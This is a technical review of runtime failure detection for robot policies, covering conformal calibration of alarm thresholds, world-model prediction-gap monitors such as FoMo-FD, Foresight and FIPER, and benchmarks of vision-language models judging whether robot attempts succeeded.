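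They tested this on a model car that had learned to drive in simulation. The gap jumped as soon as they moved the controller to the real car, before the driving score fell. Later they put socks on the rear wheels to make them slip. The score fell by about 20% because the car sometimes spun out in corners, but the average gap barely changed. The error in the predicted turning speed had a clear peak, but averaging it with the errors in the other quantities hid the peak, much as a busy kitchen hid the cup in the scene-graph comparison.

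The three-standard-deviation rule also limits the chance of a false alarm on any single check, but false alarms still add up over a run. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the car's 20 checks per second would produce one or two false alarms a minute.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration sets the threshold for a whole run instead of a single check. With 50 successful runs and a target of at most 5% false alarms, it works like this:

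1. Record 50 successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run.
3. Sort the 50 peak scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply the number of runs plus one by 95% and round up. Here, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49.
5. Use the 49th smallest peak, which is the second highest, as the threshold. Raise an alarm if any score in a new run exceeds it.

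In general, for $N$ runs and a target $\alpha$, the threshold is the peak at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

The rule works because the peak of a new successful run, if the run resembles the old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the sorted list. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, and the probability of that is 2/51, or 3.9%. A threshold at the 48th smallest peak would leave three such places, or 5.9%, which is over the target. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest peak.

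The bound holds however many checks a run contains, because each run contributes only its peak. The bound is an average over possible calibration sets, though, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. The chance that the real false-alarm rate is above 10% is 13.5% with 19 runs in the set and 3.4% with 50.

The bound limits false alarms but not missed faults, so even a monitor that ignored the camera and produced random scores would satisfy it. The bound also holds only when new runs resemble the calibration runs, so a different kitchen or a worn gripper can raise the false-alarm rate well above the target.

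### When more than one outcome is normal

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, show how much depends on the way a monitor measures the gap. Their system, FoMo-FD, watches a surgical robot do tasks such as picking up a needle or pulling back artificial tissue. Its world model takes four past images and the commanded motions, and predicts the image features four steps ahead. They trained it only on successful demonstrations and calibrated each task with 19 successful runs. They then tried several scores on 320 failed and 80 successful runs, with these results for the wrist camera:

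| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a single forecast | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Spread among 16 forecasts | 4.1% | 0% |
| How improbable the real outcome is | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| How improbable it is, ignoring the robot's commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |

The methods in the first three rows use the same world model. A needle or a piece of tissue can move in several acceptable ways, so a normal run may end up far from any single forecast, and a threshold loose enough to accept such runs misses most failures. The spread among forecasts measures how uncertain the model is, but doesn't take into account what happened.

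The third score avoids both problems. The world model has learned a transformation that turns random noise into plausible outcomes. To score a real outcome, FoMo-FD runs the transformation backward and measures how far the resulting noise is from the center of the noise distribution. Improbable outcomes should land much farther from the center than normal ones. On average, the alarm came about a second after the fault began.

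Giving the monitor the robot's commands helps most when the camera image doesn't change. When Huang and colleagues froze the image, the monitor detected 9 of 10 cases with the commands and 2 of 10 without them. A still image suggests a failure only if the robot is supposed to be moving. Camera position matters even more, since detection fell from 95.6% to 46.2% when a fixed camera replaced the one on the wrist.

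### Foresight classifies the forecast

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, presented a monitor in June 2026 for long tasks with many steps. It runs each time the policy produces a new batch of actions:

1. Take the last eight camera frames and the actions the robot is about to carry out.
2. Use a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the features of the coming images, as a list of 1,408 numbers.
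3. Feed this list, together with all the earlier ones from the same run, into a small neural network that outputs a failure score between 0 and 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold for that point in the run.

Foresight classifies the world model's internal features and never compares a forecast with the image that follows. It learns which sequences of forecasts tend to come from failed runs. Each forecast starts from fresh images, so the network could learn to detect mismatches between consecutive forecasts, but its training doesn't require this.

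The network learns only from final outcomes. If a run failed, every moment in it is labeled "failure", including the opening seconds before anything went wrong. This means people don't have to mark when each fault began, but the network can learn anything that correlates with failure, such as which tasks are difficult.

Zhang and colleagues compared Foresight with four other detectors on three simulated benchmarks. FAIL-Detect and RND learn only from successful runs and look for unusual states or actions. SAFE learns from both successful and failed runs and classifies the policy's internal features. Gauge, described below, measures a world model's prediction error. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, which would be 0.50 for random guessing.

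| Detector | LIBERO-Long (253 steps) | ManiSkill-Long (1,484 steps) | BEHAVIOR-1K (8,557 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| RND | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| SAFE | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gauge | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Foresight | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Task name alone | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The last row shows what a detector would score if it only recognized the task and knew how often the robot failed at it. This row isn't in the paper but follows from the published success rates for each task. On LIBERO-Long, the robot succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts at putting two coffee pots on a stove and in all 50 attempts at putting cream cheese and butter in a basket. Because success rates vary this much between tasks, recognizing the task would be enough to score 0.86, so Foresight's 0.89 is weak evidence that it detects failures as they happen.

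BEHAVIOR-1K is a much better test because each of its four household tasks, such as cooking hot dogs in a microwave, has 50 successes and 50 failures. Foresight leads there with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for SAFE. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. The calibration target allowed false alarms in up to 20% of successful runs. If the actual rate was 20%, Foresight detected 76% of the failures, which is far from reliable.

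The threshold varies over the run because a score that is normal during a grasp may be suspicious during a drive:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat{q}\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and spread of the scores at time $t$ in successful runs, and $\hat{q}$ comes from applying the conformal rule to each run's largest standardized score. On the two shorter benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues chose a false-alarm target of 2%. A guarantee at that level requires at least 49 successful calibration runs, but their data splits leave roughly 25 for LIBERO-Long and 10 for ManiSkill-Long. They picked the target that gave the best balanced accuracy, which probably overstates the performance of all the detectors.

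On two real robot arms, Foresight had the highest ROC-AUC in three of four settings, with scores from 0.79 to 0.93. A Foresight detector trained on runs of the policy π0.5 scored 0.94 on runs of an older policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT scored 0.56 on π0.5, barely better than chance. π0.5 sometimes misses a toy, picks up the next one and goes back for the first. ACT rarely recovers like this, so a detector trained only on ACT may treat the recovery as a failure.

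Each check takes 184 milliseconds on a data-center graphics processor, nearly all of it spent running the world model. That is fast enough for one check per batch of actions, but such a processor won't fit on most robots.

### Gauge and CheckVLA compare forecasts with images

The detector that Zhang and colleagues call Gauge comes from Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. It checks whether a four-legged robot has a good view of a pressure gauge. They trained one world model on successful videos and another on failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. Each model predicts the features of the next image, and the system measures the error once that image arrives. Each has its own threshold:

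| Success model's error | Failure model's error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| low | high | success |
| high | low | known failure |
| high | high | unfamiliar |

If both errors stay low, the rules don't assign a label. In a test with 135 videos, with thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the system correctly classified 91% of successes, 92% of known failures and 91% of unfamiliar cases. At the 95th percentile, it correctly classified only 76% of successes, because higher thresholds make both models more permissive and the system labels a case a success only if it doesn't fit the failure model.

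Separating the two kinds of failure helps the robot choose a response. It returns later to a gauge with a known problem and zooms in if an unfamiliar image is blurry. The world models don't take the robot's actions into account, because a person steered the robot. Foresight's comparison used only the success model, so it didn't test the three-way sorting.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) monitors learned policies that carry out a batch of actions open-loop, without using new observations. While the robot moves, a world model with fixed weights predicts the image features for the next few steps from the latest image and the remaining actions. A small network then scores how the gap between forecast and observation develops over time, because contact or a blocked view can cause a brief gap in a healthy run. If the score crosses a conformal threshold, the policy rewrites the remaining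 actions.

In simulated household tasks with a 5% false-alarm target, CheckVLA caught 77.9% of injected faults early enough to act on them. A version whose world model ignored the actions caught 48.6%, and one trained on shuffled actions caught 37.9%. CheckVLA succeeded at 36.1% of tasks overall, compared with 27.6% for a robot that replanned about equally often but on a fixed schedule. Replanning at better times accounts for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point difference. The rest came from how CheckVLA rewrites actions and from a memory of earlier steps.

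Its results on runs without injected faults are less impressive. Liu and colleagues split these runs by whether the world model's score was above or below a threshold. About 35% of the failures were in the low-risk group, and about 24% of the successful runs were in the high-risk group. The 24% is far above 5%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the team judged these runs at a set decision point and left out any they couldn't assign.

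### When the forecast contains the failure

Prediction-gap monitors rest on the idea that a forecast of what should happen will expose a failure. But a world model that takes the robot's actions into account forecasts what those actions will cause, which may be something else. Suppose the robot is carrying the mug to the coffee machine:

| What happens | Forecast of what should happen | Accurate forecast of what the actions will cause |
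|---|---|---|
| The mug slips although the gripper stays closed | mug in gripper: mismatch | mug in gripper: mismatch |
| The policy opens the gripper too early | mug in gripper: mismatch | mug falls: no mismatch |

In the second row, the accurate model predicts the fall and the camera records it, so the monitor detects no failure. A more accurate world model therefore makes the monitor worse at detecting mistakes in the policy's own commands. The monitor remains good at detecting slips, collisions and motors that don't do what the policy commanded.

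FoMo-FD partly avoids the problem because its world model was trained only on successful demonstrations. These include no examples of a gripper opening too early, so the model's forecast after such a command is unlikely to be accurate, and the error helps reveal the failure. FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of the failures that the experimenters induced and 87.8% of those that the policy made on its own. The difference is consistent with this explanation, but the policy's own failures may also have been less obvious.

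Frequent updates can also hide a failure. Once the mug is on the floor, the next forecast starts from an image with the mug on the floor, and the mismatch disappears. Huang and colleagues suggest that an abnormal recent history may weaken their score in this way. The scene-graph forecast described earlier kept the mismatch because it started from the first scene. CheckVLA still does better with frequent updates, catching 77.9% of faults with them and 62.8% without, because long forecasts drift. Since updating erases the mismatch, a monitor that updates often has to raise the alarm while the fault is happening. Like the scene-graph forecast, it also misses a cup that was in the coffee machine from the start.

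### A bias toward success

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current world models tend to predict success even for actions that fail. One of the models tested predicts both future images and a value for how well the task will go. The researchers gave it 484 action sequences that had failed when replayed in a simulator. It assigned 79% of them a value above 0.5, which the researchers counted as a prediction of success.

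The likely cause is the training data, which consists mostly of successful demonstrations. If the data contains only one action for each situation, a model can fit it perfectly without learning what a different action would do.

The repair, CureWM, adds those different actions to the training data. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations and changed the actions from some point onward, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They replayed each altered version to check whether it failed, then trained the model further on both the failures and the versions that still succeeded. The share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5 fell to 30% in the main repaired model and to an average of 38% across four repaired models. But the main model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%.

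Giving a high value to fewer failing sequences isn't always an improvement. On a set of longer tasks, the original model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also gave a low value to over 99% of successful ones. The repair changed almost nothing on these tasks. The type of failure in the training data also mattered. With equal numbers of examples, failures made by altering demonstrations widened the difference in value between successful and failing actions to 0.124, while failures collected from the robot's policy widened it only to 0.014.

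The effect on failure detection was clearest in simulated kitchens, where recall three quarters of the way through an episode rose from 53% to 70% at a 10% false-positive rate. But those runs were part of the training data, so the results may not hold for new ones. On 225 drawer and door runs that the model hadn't trained on, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.84. The same model also controls the robot, and this version succeeded slightly less often at opening drawers and closing doors.

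In tests on a real robot arm moving a cup, the unrepaired model forecast success for 27 of 30 failing sequences, and the repaired model did so for 10. A forecast counted as a success if the predicted image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. In one published example where the robot lets go of the cup, the repaired model predicts the release, but the unrepaired model predicts that the robot keeps holding it.

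The bias harms any monitor that judges the forecast itself, most clearly one that tests plans before the robot moves. In *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026), a vision-language model proposes three plans, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and a trained critic picks the one whose predicted outcome best fits the goal. If the world model predicted success for every plan, the critic would have no basis for choosing among them. Eze and Crick included plans with unmet preconditions in the training data, which should help. On a real arm, every plan their system carried out was correct, compared with 93% for the vision-language model alone. Task success rose much more, from 32 to 50 of 60 runs, but only four of the original failures were due to a bad plan. In the others, the arm failed to carry out a correct plan.

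Foresight also evaluates the forecast, so the bias could affect it too. The risk is probably smaller because Zhang and colleagues trained its predictor on failed runs as well as successful ones.

The same bias can help a monitor that compares the forecast with the camera image. If the policy releases the cup too early, the unrepaired model still predicts a cup in the gripper, so the monitor can detect the failure from the mismatch with the image. That mismatch disappears with the repaired model, because it predicts the release. Xu and colleagues didn't test a monitor of this kind, so nobody knows how many more failures it would miss with the repaired model. A robot that needs to test actions in advance and also check forecasts against the camera may be better off with two world models, a repaired one for testing actions and one trained only on successes for the camera comparison.

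## Monitoring in unfamiliar conditions with FIPER and AESOP

A robot in a stranger's kitchen will encounter many things that are new to it, and most of them will be harmless. A monitor there has to tell novelty from failure, which gives four cases:

| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | The robot makes coffee in its usual kitchen | The usual mug slips out of the gripper |
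| Unfamiliar conditions | The robot handles its first glass mug without trouble | The robot misjudges the edge of the glass and knocks the mug over |

A monitor that raises an alarm at anything unusual is wrong in two cases. It interrupts a robot that is coping with an unfamiliar glass mug, and it misses the failure when a familiar mug slips.

Robots can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones, and neither is rare. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on 1,500 simulated runs, 1,050 of which included changes such as larger blocks or moved targets. According to their published success rates, about 430 runs succeeded despite the changes and about 180 failed without any. Used as a failure monitor, even a perfect novelty detector would therefore have misclassified about 41% of all runs and raised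 false alarms in about 61% of the successful ones.

Real novelty detectors can do just as badly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports results from a simulated task in which two robots close a box. Three detectors that measured how unusual the scene looked raised false alarms in 2–5% of successful runs with familiar boxes. When the size and shape of the box changed, all three flagged every run, successful or not.

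A high score for detecting novelty is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect failure. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj et al., 2025) describes a detector that forecasts the movements of a ship and a mobile robot, and classifies each forecast as familiar or unfamiliar and as confident or uncertain. The detector reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.98 at recognizing disturbances such as wind and waves, but an alarm in a strong wind would count as correct even if the ship held its course.

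### FIPER's two scores

FIPER, a monitor that Römer and colleagues presented in October 2025, raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unusual and its policy's choice of action also seems uncertain. It learns only from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real-world task.

The novelty score is the distance between the outputs of two neural networks, $\lVert f(O) - g(O) \rVert$, where $O$ is the image features that the policy uses. The network $g$ has fixed random weights, and $f$ learns to copy its output on successful runs. The copy is accurate for familiar features but poor for unfamiliar ones, which therefore get higher scores.

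The uncertainty score exploits the fact that the policy is partly random and can generate many different action sequences from the same image. FIPER generates between 30 and 256 of them and divides the space around the gripper into cells. If a share $p_c$ of the sequences puts the gripper in cell $c$ at a given moment, the entropy for that moment is

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Suppose half of 32 sequences pass a vase on the left and half on the right. They occupy two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 fall in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. The variance could be the same in both cases, so it wouldn't show whether the policy is split between two clear options or has no clear option.

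FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent checks, so one odd image isn't enough for an alarm. These are the results for the five tasks:

| Task | What changed | Failures predicted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push two blocks into matching boxes (simulated) | Block sizes, box positions | 75% | 43% |
| Place a block in a target area (simulated) | Block sizes, target position | 84% | 38% |
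| Push a T-shaped block into position (simulated) | Shape and size of the block | 98% | 56% |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | Position and twist of the rope | 100% | 30% |
| Push a chair under a table (real) | Starting position of the chair | 100% | 7% |

On average, FIPER predicted 91% of the failures, but it raised false alarms in 35% of the successful runs. Its balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best competing detector. In the rope task, the camera couldn't show one change at first, because a twisted rope looked normal until the robot put one end down and it sprang back.

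Most of FIPER's performance seems to come from the uncertainty score. Used alone, it predicted 92% of failures, with false alarms in 44% of successful runs. Adding the novelty score reduced false alarms by only 1–3 percentage points in each simulated task. Most of the average improvement comes from the chair task, where false alarms fell from 40% to 7%, but that task had only about 13 successful runs, so the drop represents four or five runs. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that did best in their tests, for both FIPER and its competitors, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

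### Requiring both scores or either one

FIPER could instead raise an alarm as soon as either score exceeds its threshold. The table compares the two rules for three types of threshold, with alarm times given as fractions of the maximum run length.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures predicted | False alarms | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
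| Both | Conformal, varies over the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either | Conformal, varies over the run | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

With a separate threshold for each moment, the "either" rule flags nearly every run, so it catches every failure almost immediately. The rule is most useful with the constant threshold. It then predicts 2 percentage points more of the failures than the standard FIPER in the first row and raises the alarm about a third sooner, but it also gives false alarms in 57% of successful runs instead of 35%. Römer and colleagues suggest the "either" rule for settings where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

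The 91% comes from the threshold set separately for each moment, which has no proven limit on false alarms over a whole run. The two conformal thresholds have a proven limit in familiar conditions. That limit still holds when an alarm requires both scores to be too high, because this can't happen more often than either score being too high. If either score alone can trigger an alarm, the two false-alarm rates can add up, so each score would need a limit of half the target rate.

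### What carries over from policies to plans

FIPER monitors the low-level policy that moves the arm. It doesn't take the plan as input, so it can't check whether the plan still works. If the plan leaves out filling the water tank, the policy may still place the mug with low uncertainty in a familiar kitchen, and neither score will rise. The same is true if the policy picks up the wrong mug with low uncertainty. When FIPER raises an alarm, it doesn't identify a false precondition that the planner could fix.

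Requiring a second sign of trouble should still be useful for monitoring plans. A new object on the counter could prompt a closer look, with replanning only if a precondition also fails or the language model's choice of next step keeps changing. Novelty that persists over several checks should also get more weight. But the 91% figure is not evidence of how well such a monitor would work, because it depends on the entropy of arm movements.

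### AESOP's fast check and slow judgment

An earlier system, AESOP, asks a language model whether something unfamiliar is dangerous. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed it for fast robots such as drones, which can crash while waiting for the answer. It works as follows:

1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description, such as "a keyboard on the ground".
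2. A small language model converts the description into a list of numbers. AESOP compares this list with those of earlier normal scenes and flags the scene if even the closest matches are too different. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores that the normal scenes get when AESOP compares each with the rest.
3. If the scene is unusual, a larger language model receives the description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It decides whether to continue or which fallback to use.
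4. Until the answer arrives, the controller follows a path that keeps the fallbacks within reach.

For the last step, the controller plans a route to each available fallback and requires all the routes to share the same first $K$ time steps, where $K$ is the longest the language model may take to answer. This usually makes the drone slow down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone then reaches the chosen fallback within its planning horizon, if the model of its motion is accurate and the language model answers within $K$ steps. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model chooses well.

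One AESOP experiment used written descriptions of air-taxi flights to test whether a language model could tell when a fallback was needed. GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step, and in 65% and 6% when it had to answer immediately. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's delay reached it in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for an escape route only after detecting the danger reached it in 15%.

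On a real drone, the fast check took about 0.05 seconds. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered it, and the language model correctly let the drone land. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the model chose the alternative site, and when both sites were occupied, it had the drone hover. This test used GPT-3.5, which took 3 seconds on average. GPT-4 took 19 seconds, far more than the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation.

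AESOP's language model mainly corrects false alarms about harmless novelty. It can't catch a fault that the fast check misses, because it never receives that scene. In a familiar kitchen, the fast check might miss a mug slipping from the robot's grip if the scene afterwards resembles normal scenes from before the robot picked it up.

The models in these tests are now several generations old, but the two-stage design is still in use. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes fallbacks in general terms, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone, so that the robot can look for suitable places instead of relying on fixed locations. Sinha and colleagues also suggested learning from the language model's judgments, so that the same harmless object wouldn't trigger the model twice. The growing store of scene graphs described earlier does this, but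 one wrong approval could hide the same fault in future.

### Why calibrated bounds lapse

A conformal limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and some of FIPER's test runs didn't. The false-alarm targets ranged from 1% to 10%, with an average of 5.5%, but the two conformal thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 13% and 16% when an alarm needed both scores. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to the unfamiliar runs and expect that more calibration runs, kept separate from the training runs, could help. More runs would allow lower targets, since ten calibration runs can't support any target below 9%, but the limit still wouldn't be guaranteed for unfamiliar runs.

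Sinha and colleagues found a much larger effect in simulated driving. A version of their fast check that compared images directly had a false-alarm rate of 5% when the stored normal images included the test routes and 57% when they did not, because new streets looked different even when nothing on them mattered. Comparing written lists of objects avoided this problem, which supports using symbolic descriptions in plan monitoring too, although the lists must be correct.

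New tasks can have a similar effect. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set several monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate on simulated tasks. A simple monitor that timed how long the arm had been still had a false-alarm rate of about 7% on new runs. The rate was 26.5% on held-out tasks for a monitor that classified the policy's internal features.

Setting a new threshold from successful runs in the new kitchen can restore the limit on false alarms there, but it may lower recall. In this invented example, the highest scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution, and the new kitchen raises them by two standard deviations. In both kitchens, failed runs average four standard deviations above the successful runs from the old kitchen.

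| Setting | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Old kitchen | 4% | 99% |
| New kitchen, old threshold | 59% | 99% |
| New kitchen, new threshold | 4% | 59% |

The new threshold removes the extra false alarms, but the monitor misses two in five failures because the scores of successful and failed runs now overlap more. Fixing this would require a score that better separates the two.

Recalibration is also slow. A policy that succeeds 36% of the time, as FIPER's did in the altered block-placing task, would need about 53 attempts to produce the 19 successful runs required for a 5% false-alarm target. Pooling runs from many kitchens limits the false-alarm rate only on average, and the rate in one kitchen may be far higher. A robot could update its threshold continuously, but then a slowly wearing gripper might come to count as normal. Recalibration also cannot prepare a monitor for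 a one-time event, such as a fire on the landing site.

### Sentinel's 97%

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Sentinel, a system that combines a vision-language model with a detector of erratic behavior. Sentinel caught over 97% of "unknown" failures, where "unknown" means that the detector had no examples of failure to learn from.

The policy repeatedly plans its next few actions, and each new plan overlaps in time with the previous one. Sentinel compares many sampled versions of the overlapping parts and adds up the differences over the run to detect when the robot's plans are inconsistent. The vision-language model checks the video for a robot that moves consistently but makes no progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. The same rule caused many false alarms in FIPER, but Sentinel's two detectors each raise fairly few and tend to catch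 different failures. On simulated tasks where the robot mostly failed without erratic movement, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures. Combining the two detectors raised this to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

The 97% applies to policies trained on a single task each, in tests where the experimenters changed the size, shape or position of objects. The consistency check used 50 successful runs to set its threshold for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. The vision-language model was GPT-4o for one simulated task and Claude for another. In the real task, which was pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures, the true recall could be as low as about 69%.

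The result may not carry over to other tasks. Römer and colleagues tested a version of the consistency check with a sliding window and without the vision-language model. It caught every failure in the chair data but only 9% in the block-sorting task, and 52% on average. Sentinel also has no guaranteed limit on missed failures. Such a limit would require a sample of failed runs and would cover only failures similar to those in the sample.

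### Measuring delay and false alarms per hour

FIPER's alarm came, on average, 30% of the way through the longest permitted run. Whether that is early depends on when the fault begins, since an alarm at 30% comes before a fault that begins at 60% but after one that begins at 10%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines lead time as the interval between an alarm and a specified failure event, so it is meaningful only if both have been identified. For a monitor that detects faults after they begin, the equivalent measure is the delay between the start of the fault and the alarm. If the mug slips at 12 seconds and the alarm comes at 14, the delay is 2 seconds.

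*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) measures delay this way for faulty sensor stations and plots it against false alarms at different thresholds. A missed fault counts as a delay lasting until the end of the observation period, so missing difficult faults can't improve a detector's average. However, its "false alarm rate" is the share of alarms that are false, or 1 minus precision, whereas the rate reported for most robot monitors is the share of successful runs with an alarm.

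Measuring from the onset also guards against crediting a monitor just because failed runs last longer. All 262 failures collected by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When they used only the early part of each run, one monitor's ROC-AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.64. Sentinel's running total could benefit from the same effect, because it keeps growing in longer runs.

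False alarms per hour of operation would show how often a robot interrupts people, but robot researchers still tend to use rates per run. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), for example, sets its threshold so that 5% of successful runs cause a false alarm. A robot that works without a break and always succeeds would then raise three false alarms an hour if each task takes one minute, but only about one every three hours if each takes ten.

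False-alarm rates per check also need converting to alarms per hour or day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) does this for industrial plants, where a detector that checks every 30 seconds with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 29 false alarms a day. At DoReMi's five checks a second, the same rate would produce 180 an hour.

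## How often vision-language models misjudge the outcome

A correct expected state does not help if the monitor misreads the scene, for instance by reporting that a dropped mug is still in the gripper. DoReMi's yes-or-no checks depend on reading the scene correctly, as does any system that has a model judge from images whether a step worked.

### FailBench and balanced accuracy

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) compiles 2,197 recordings of robot arms attempting tabletop tasks, 1,176 of which show failures. The recordings come from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, rather than being staged or created by editing the data. The researchers gave 13 models each recording and its instruction, and asked whether the attempt had succeeded.

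As in the Foresight tests, the measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes accepted. Guessing scores 0.50. RoboFAC, a detector trained on robot failures, shows why plain accuracy can mislead. On 60 clips from its own dataset, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53. The dataset's published test set has 960 failures and only 244 successes. If RoboFAC had the same error rates there, its plain accuracy would be 81%, almost exactly the figure its developers reported.

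The table shows six general models and five detectors trained on robot failures. The overall score averages 13 sources and leaves out the last one, because it contains only failures.

| Model | Type | All sources | Staged mistakes | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
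| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detector | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| ViFailback-8B | failure detector | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | general | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-3B | failure detector | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

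Every failure detector did worse than every general model except the smallest. Two other models, trained for general robot work, scored 0.61 and 0.54.

Even the best score is too low for a monitor that acts on every answer. Suppose a model detects 77% of failures and accepts 77% of successes, and 2% of a robot's steps fail. In 1,000 checks, it would raise about 15 correct alarms and 225 false ones.

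Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested several on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that his detector had not trained on. GPT-6.1 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 79%, GPT-6 Astra 78% and Claude Opus 5.5 74%. The models saw only four images per attempt, so they might do better with more.

### Visible movement and physical contact

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models judge well when the outcome can be seen from which object moved, but do little better than chance when it depends on physical contact. A camera can easily show that the robot picked up the red cup instead of the blue one, but images of a peg fully in its hole and one not quite in may differ by only a few dozen pixels.

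The best evidence is the assembly data, in which people steered a robot arm through tasks on a standard test board. No model scored above 0.60 on these data in the main comparison. With only 124 clips, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the best model was only slightly better than a coin toss.

The general rule is less certain. The team inspected a small share of the errors by hand, did not label the whole benchmark by type of failure, and describes the pattern as an impression. Assembly also differs from the other sources because it requires knowledge of the board and involves very small parts. The easiest source, where Gemma scored 0.95, includes failed grasps, which are contact failures. People made those mistakes on purpose, which may have made them easier to see.

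Making the important part of the image easier to find helps a little. Gemini 3 Flash first marked the region that would show the outcome, then judged the recording cropped to that region. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797 overall, but only from 0.57 to 0.59 on assembly. The best assembly result in any variant was 0.65, from Gemma with everything outside the region blacked out.

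Cameras may be the wrong sensor for such cases. Four of the sources include force or sound recordings, but none of the models received them. The gripper-width check described earlier tests for an empty grasp more directly than any image can.

### False alarms or missed faults

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model tends to stop runs that are going well or miss failures. Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma, in the reasoning it wrote before answering, tended to assume success unless something proved otherwise. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside it. In another, grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but the other two cameras show them on the table. Gemma answered "success" even though it had all three views.

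Other models err in the opposite direction. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, showed 1,032 simulated recordings to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two general models from 2025. Half of the recordings for each task showed failures, so the published precision and recall are enough to calculate both error rates:

| Task | GPT-4.1: false alarms | GPT-4.1: missed faults | Gemini: false alarms | Gemini: missed faults |
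|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object near another | 75% | 5% | 27% | 57% |
| Pick up an object | 46% | 16% | 16% | 54% |
| Put an object in a container | 26% | 2% | 35% | 18% |
| Put an object on another | 25% | 3% | 13% | 42% |

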